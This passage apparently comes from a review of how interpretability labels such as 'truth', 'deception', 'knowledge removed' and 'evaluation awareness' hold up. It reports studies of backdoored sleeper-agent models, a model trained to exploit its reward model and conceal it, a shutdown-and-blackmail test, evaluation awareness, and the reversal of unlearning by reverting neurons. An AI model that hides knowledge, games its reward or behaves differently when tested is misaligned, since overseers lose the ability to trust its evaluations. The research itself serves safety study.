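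Some of the disagreements may have come from problems with the papers' labels. Tigges and colleagues had labeled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues found that, on 150 passages of ordinary text, this head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The head may still act as a previous-token head in the sentences used for the original study, but declining to call it one is a defensible answer, and an agent would have lost marks for it.

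Agreement with the papers was no more reliable as a sign of good research. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the name-mover heads by layer and number, so it could have matched the published labels from memory. To test how much it relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so it was using the evidence to some extent. With less scrambling, its accuracy hardly changed, either because it had memorized the answers or because it could still make out the real results.

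Haklay and colleagues also tried a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers in advance. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swapped pairs of heads in five of the circuits and scored each way of grouping the heads from −1 to 1, where a positive score means that heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. The groups in the published papers scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groups therefore reflect real similarities, but in some circuits heads with the same label were hardly more interchangeable than heads with different labels. The test also doesn't show what a group of similar heads does, so researchers still have to choose a label and rule out the alternatives.

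## How wrong labels have affected conclusions about safety

Researchers have relied on functional labels to claim that they could read what a model believes, find where it stores a fact, or delete what it knows about hacking. Later experiments indicated that all three claims were mistaken or overstated. However, there is no public record of a developer making a harmful decision, such as releasing a dangerous model, because a component had the wrong label.

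Safety decisions may depend on labels more often in future. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on present-day safety work, including monitoring models for misaligned behaviour and investigating its causes. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text reveals less of it.

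### "Truth" directions

A probe trained on answers that people have checked may learn what people believe instead of what the model knows. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this by finding a direction for truth without using any correct answers. Their method has three steps:

1. Write each question in two versions, such as a film review followed by "positive" and the same review followed by "negative".
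2. Record the activations for both versions, and subtract each version's average so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last.
3. Train a probe to give each version a probability *p* of being true. The two probabilities should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0.

loss = [*p*(positive) − (1 − *p*(negative))]² + [the smaller of the two probabilities]²

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. They also stayed accurate when a prompt led the model to answer wrongly. Burns and colleagues called this an initial step towards discovering what models know, distinct from what they say. If the label "truth" was right, people might one day use such a probe to detect a model's lies on subjects that no human could check.

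Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any yes-or-no property of a review, such as whether it mentions a dog. Suppose a probe gives the "positive" version a probability of 1 and the "negative" version 0 when the review mentions a dog, and does the reverse when it doesn't. For a review that mentions a dog, the loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + 0², which is 0. The loss is also 0 for a review that doesn't, so the probe gets a perfect score even though its output doesn't depend on whether the reviewer liked the film.

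Their experiments showed that the method finds whatever distinction is most prominent. When they added "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each review, the probe sorted the reviews by the added word. When they added the opinion of an invented character called Alice, the probe predicted Alice's opinion. A probe trained on the correct answers could still read them from the activations, so that information was still available.

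Burns and colleagues tested whether their probes gave correct answers, but not the method's specificity, meaning whether it would find truth rather than another property. Truth may have been the most prominent distinction in their original questions. A lie detector would have to work in harder cases. For example, a model with information its users lack might represent the users' answer as strongly as its own, and nothing in the method determines which one a probe would detect.

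Training a probe on correct answers removes some of this ambiguity but does not ensure that its label holds for other kinds of statements. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones could fail when the statements contained "not".

### Where a model stores a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" so that it no longer predicted "Seattle". Then they restored one activation at a time. Restoring the output of middle-layer MLP blocks at the last token of the subject was especially effective at recovering the answer.

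"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that MLP blocks in the model's middle layers store facts about a subject, and supported this by editing the weights of one such block to make the model give a new answer. If the label was right, a developer could remove a private or dangerous fact by finding and editing the layer that stores it.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by comparing the causal tracing results for each fact with how well an edit worked in different layers. Tracing gave no useful guidance about which layer to edit when replacing a fact, and edits could succeed in layers where tracing had not located the fact. Among the other kinds of edit they tried, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing helped predict success for only one, and even there the choice of layer was a much better predictor.

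Both sets of results can be right. Suppose layer 6 raises the logit of "Paris" by 3 when the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower. If a researcher edits layer 10 to raise the logit of "Rome" by 5, the model answers "Rome", although layer 10 never stored the fact and layer 6 still promotes "Paris". Meng and colleagues' edits therefore showed that changing the middle layers was sufficient to alter the answer. The label "stored here" also implied that those layers were a better place to edit than others, but nobody had compared the layers fact by fact.

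When an edited model gives a new answer, that doesn't prove the old one is gone. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) edited facts out of models such as GPT-J, then recovered them 38% of the time, partly by reading the activations of intermediate layers.

Facts also seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap tested 18 facts, and for 15 of them they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose the answer, according to a Chinese news report on their work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). When they changed the neurons that helped the model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Borges fits the remaining clues, since both were famous Latin American authors. If a developer removed a dangerous fact this way, the model might give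 a plausible wrong answer instead.

### "Knowledge removed"

Unlearning methods train a model to forget a subject, such as how to attack computer systems. Developers usually check the result with multiple-choice questions, and if the model scores no better than guessing, they may describe the knowledge as "removed". That label describes a change to the weights, but the evidence for it comes from only one kind of behaviour.

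In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. They examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity. They used WMDP-cyber, a test of 1,987 questions with four options each. Some of the models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, when they had to choose A, B, C or D.

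The researchers then removed the answer letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct text first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. A high ranking doesn't prove knowledge by itself, because one answer may sound more natural than the others even without the question. But the researchers also found how several of the unlearning methods suppressed the answers, and they reversed the effect by changing small parts of the models.

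Four unlearning methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) mostly acted near the output. The correct answer still emerged in the middle layers, but later layers suppressed it. Training had increased the activation of some neurons that are active on all text, typically by 3 to 50 times, and by hundreds of times under TAR. In some unlearned models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made suppressed answers rank first again. Judging by how many neurons it took to remove a single fact, a few dozen could hardly contain much knowledge of cybersecurity, so the rest of the model must still have held it.

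Other methods acted more like a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a particular trigger appears. The trigger was text about cybersecurity, which disrupted the model's internal computations. The methods that looked most successful on the multiple-choice test belonged to this group. Unlearning with K-FADE or CUT shifted the model's activations in one direction on cybersecurity questions. Removing that direction raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

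*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* argues that claiming to have removed information is stronger than claiming to have made it hard to extract, because someone may later find a new jailbreak that extracts information still in the model. A better test is to retrain the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and ask about other forgotten facts that can't be deduced from them. If accuracy on those other facts returns, the model had kept them. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used this test and recovered 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning.

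*AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which models passed standard tests of forgetting but revealed the supposedly forgotten information when researchers reworded the questions or prompted more strategically. The highest recovery rate was 84.3%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

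The evidence in these cases did not establish generality. A low score on one question format is evidence only that a model fails to answer questions in that format. Hiding knowledge can still be useful, particularly if users can reach the model only through a company's website. It gives much less protection when anyone can download the weights and then edit or retrain them. The changes to the weights may also reveal what the developer tried to hide. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and finds that the largest directions of change correspond to new behaviours. In unlearned models, the method identifies the topics that unlearning targeted.

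Anthropic has tested a different approach called GRAM, which directs knowledge of a chosen subject into a separate module during training so that developers can remove the module afterwards. This would better justify the label "knowledge removed". But Anthropic has not tried the method on its largest models, and it tested only how well models predicted text about the subject, not how well they performed practical tasks. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too closely connected to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

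### "Deception" features and probes

The label "deception" has supported an argument about whether models have experiences. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) prompted models to focus on their own processing and then asked whether they had any subjective experience. The researchers also steered Llama 3.3 70B using learned features labelled as related to deception and role-play. The model claimed to have experiences in 96% of trials when they suppressed these features and in 16% when they strengthened them.

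If the features represent deception, suppressing them should make the model more honest. This would suggest that the model's usual denials of experience are insincere, rather than its claims of experience. Berg and colleagues supported this reading by showing that suppressing the features also improved the model's answers on TruthfulQA, but they stated that their results are not direct evidence of consciousness.

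The argument depends heavily on the label "deception" being correct. Developers train chat models to say that they are AI systems without feelings, so suppressing a feature that helps produce this disclaimer would give the same result whether or not the disclaimer is true. The improvement on TruthfulQA doesn't settle whether the label is correct, because a model can repeat a common myth without trying to deceive anyone. A more decisive test would include denials that are certainly true, such as the model's denial that it ate breakfast this morning. If suppressing the features made the model say that it did eat breakfast, the label would be wrong.

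Deception probes raise a similar problem. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers, then tested them in more realistic situations, such as a model concealing insider trading. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this inadequate as a robust defence.

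Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a deception detector's score is hard to interpret because nobody has a good set of genuine examples of deception to test on. To label an example as deceptive, a researcher must know that the model believes one thing and is trying to make someone believe another. A false statement could also be a mistake. A model that lies because its prompt tells it to is following instructions, and one that lies in a story may be playing a character. A probe could distinguish such lies from honest answers by detecting the instruction or the role, and then miss a model that deceives for its own reasons.

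Researchers can get clearer examples by training a model to misbehave. Sleeper agents are models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, then pursue a harmful goal. Anthropic built "defection probes" for such models from the difference in a model's activations between answering "yes" and "no" to general questions, such as whether it is doing something dangerous. Building them required no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Given one prompt on which the model would misbehave and one on which it would not, the probes ranked the pair correctly more than 99% of the time.

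This result supports "defection direction" as a name for something that predicts misbehaviour in those models, but it does not show that the direction controls the misbehaviour. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues built directions from six of Anthropic's questions and used them to steer 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. The directions were no better than random ones at switching off the backdoors. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model would not know the trigger.

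Harabor and colleagues' result is compatible with Anthropic's, which concerned only prediction and came from different models. But it rules out using the detector's direction as an off switch, which would have been a natural next step. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a safety intervention could look more narrowly targeted than it is.

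### "Evaluation awareness"

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than it does with real users. Anthropic looked for internal signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported the results in the model's system card, a safety report published with its release in 2025. Researchers suppressed representations labelled as related to being tested, using random learned features as a control. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some of the tests. If the label was correct, this suggested that good test results partly depended on the model recognising the tests.

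Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a way to find such awareness when the model doesn't mention it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model. One reads a single activation and writes a description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction:

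variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 means they are perfect. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. A high score doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the researchers began by training both copies on summaries written by Claude. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

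In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was going to shut it down and was having an affair. It chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's descriptions referred to a "constructed scenario" designed to manipulate it.

Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that should strengthen or weaken that belief and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed too. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if a grading model found a reference to testing in the NLA's description of any of them. On a sample of 186 descriptions, the grader agreed with two of the researchers 97% of the time.

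| Change | Expected awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real coding sessions instead of tests | Lower | 4% of sessions counted as aware; more than 5% of responses did in 10 of 16 tests |
| Steering towards "this is a test" | Higher | Higher in all six tests |
| Steering away from it | Lower | Lower in all six tests |
| More realistic prompts | Lower | Equal or lower in all 11 tests, with several differences small enough to be chance |

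In seven of the ten tests with rates above 5%, the model never mentioned being tested. The steering vector came from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a similar prompt that did not. The steering result is useful because general damage to the model would be unlikely to raise awareness when steering in one direction and lower it when steering in the other.

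These checks support the label "represents that this is a test" better than "believes that it is being tested". The two coding sessions that counted as aware were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure also responds to evaluation as a topic. A description that mentioned a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a well-known science test) also counted as awareness, although a model could recognise the style without concluding that it was being tested. More realistic prompts remove both the style and any reason for suspicion, so they can't distinguish recognising the style from suspecting a test. If steering adds the idea of a test to the activations, an accurate NLA should report it whether or not the model acts on it.

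Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a related label using a random vector as a control. They told Opus 4.6 in its system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one and didn't mention the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. This produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the vector was not just promoting a word the researchers had inserted. However, the result was fragile, and they could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

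The rates also don't measure how confident the model is that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, probably because the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare tests or conditions.

### When a description mentions deception

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For example, a description generated when the model was given a text about Korean historical records included a source that the text did not mention. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training even as reconstruction improved, so a good reconstruction score does not make an individual claim reliable.

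Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, and a researcher who read only those could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model had planned to mislead the user.

But the references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy without planning to deceive. They then traced how learned features influenced the answer. Features for a number ending in 91 were active before the tool ran, and the model attended more strongly to this earlier result than to the tool's. The tracing supported a different explanation, that the model had worked out the answer itself and relied on that.

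### Labels that have been useful in practice

Labels have worked best when researchers could check them against something outside the activations. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language, often well before it began to answer. The researchers then suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

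NLAs also helped in a test with a known solution. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the model that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Auditing agents with an NLA could identify this as the cause of habits such as adding chocolate to recipes, without access to the training data. Features from a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help, because they revealed individual habits but not the reason behind them. The results depended on the layer, as an NLA trained on a later one revealed many of the habits but did not mention the scoring model.

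Individual neurons can also detect harmful text without additional training. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. Calling them "harm detectors" here means only that their activity indicates harmful text, which a researcher can measure directly. The label can be correct even if the model doesn't use them when deciding whether to refuse.

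An earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), identified a much larger group, about 5% of neurons, as "safety neurons". Patching their activations restored more than 90% of a model's safety performance without affecting its general abilities. In a model with 460,000 neurons, 5% would be about 23,000, and a group that large could have many functions. The neurons that mattered most for safety also overlapped substantially with those that mattered for helpfulness, although the two required different patterns of activation. The name "safety neurons" is therefore too narrow, and removing these neurons would probably also make a model less helpful.

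The most demanding practical test of neuron labels came from an audit of 68 fine-tuned models. Of these, 58 had a hidden behaviour, such as inserting false facts or giving hints about a secret word while refusing to say it. The other ten were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each model three times with each of three sets of tools, without knowing what the model had been trained to do. 凤凰网 gives the results for the 58 models with something to find:

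| Tools | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs only | 40% |
| Also steering along the largest changes made by fine-tuning | 61% |
| Also readings from individual neurons | 75% |

The rise from 61% to 75% is the fairest estimate of what the neurons contributed, because the second auditor could already examine how fine-tuning had changed the model. One of the models talked about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the auditor's prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in earlier training, which would explain why labels from the original model remained informative.

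Another copy of Claude Opus 5.5 judged the audits using descriptions of how each model had been trained. The percentages also leave out the ten clean models, so they do not measure how often an auditor with neuron labels would report that a harmless model is hiding something.
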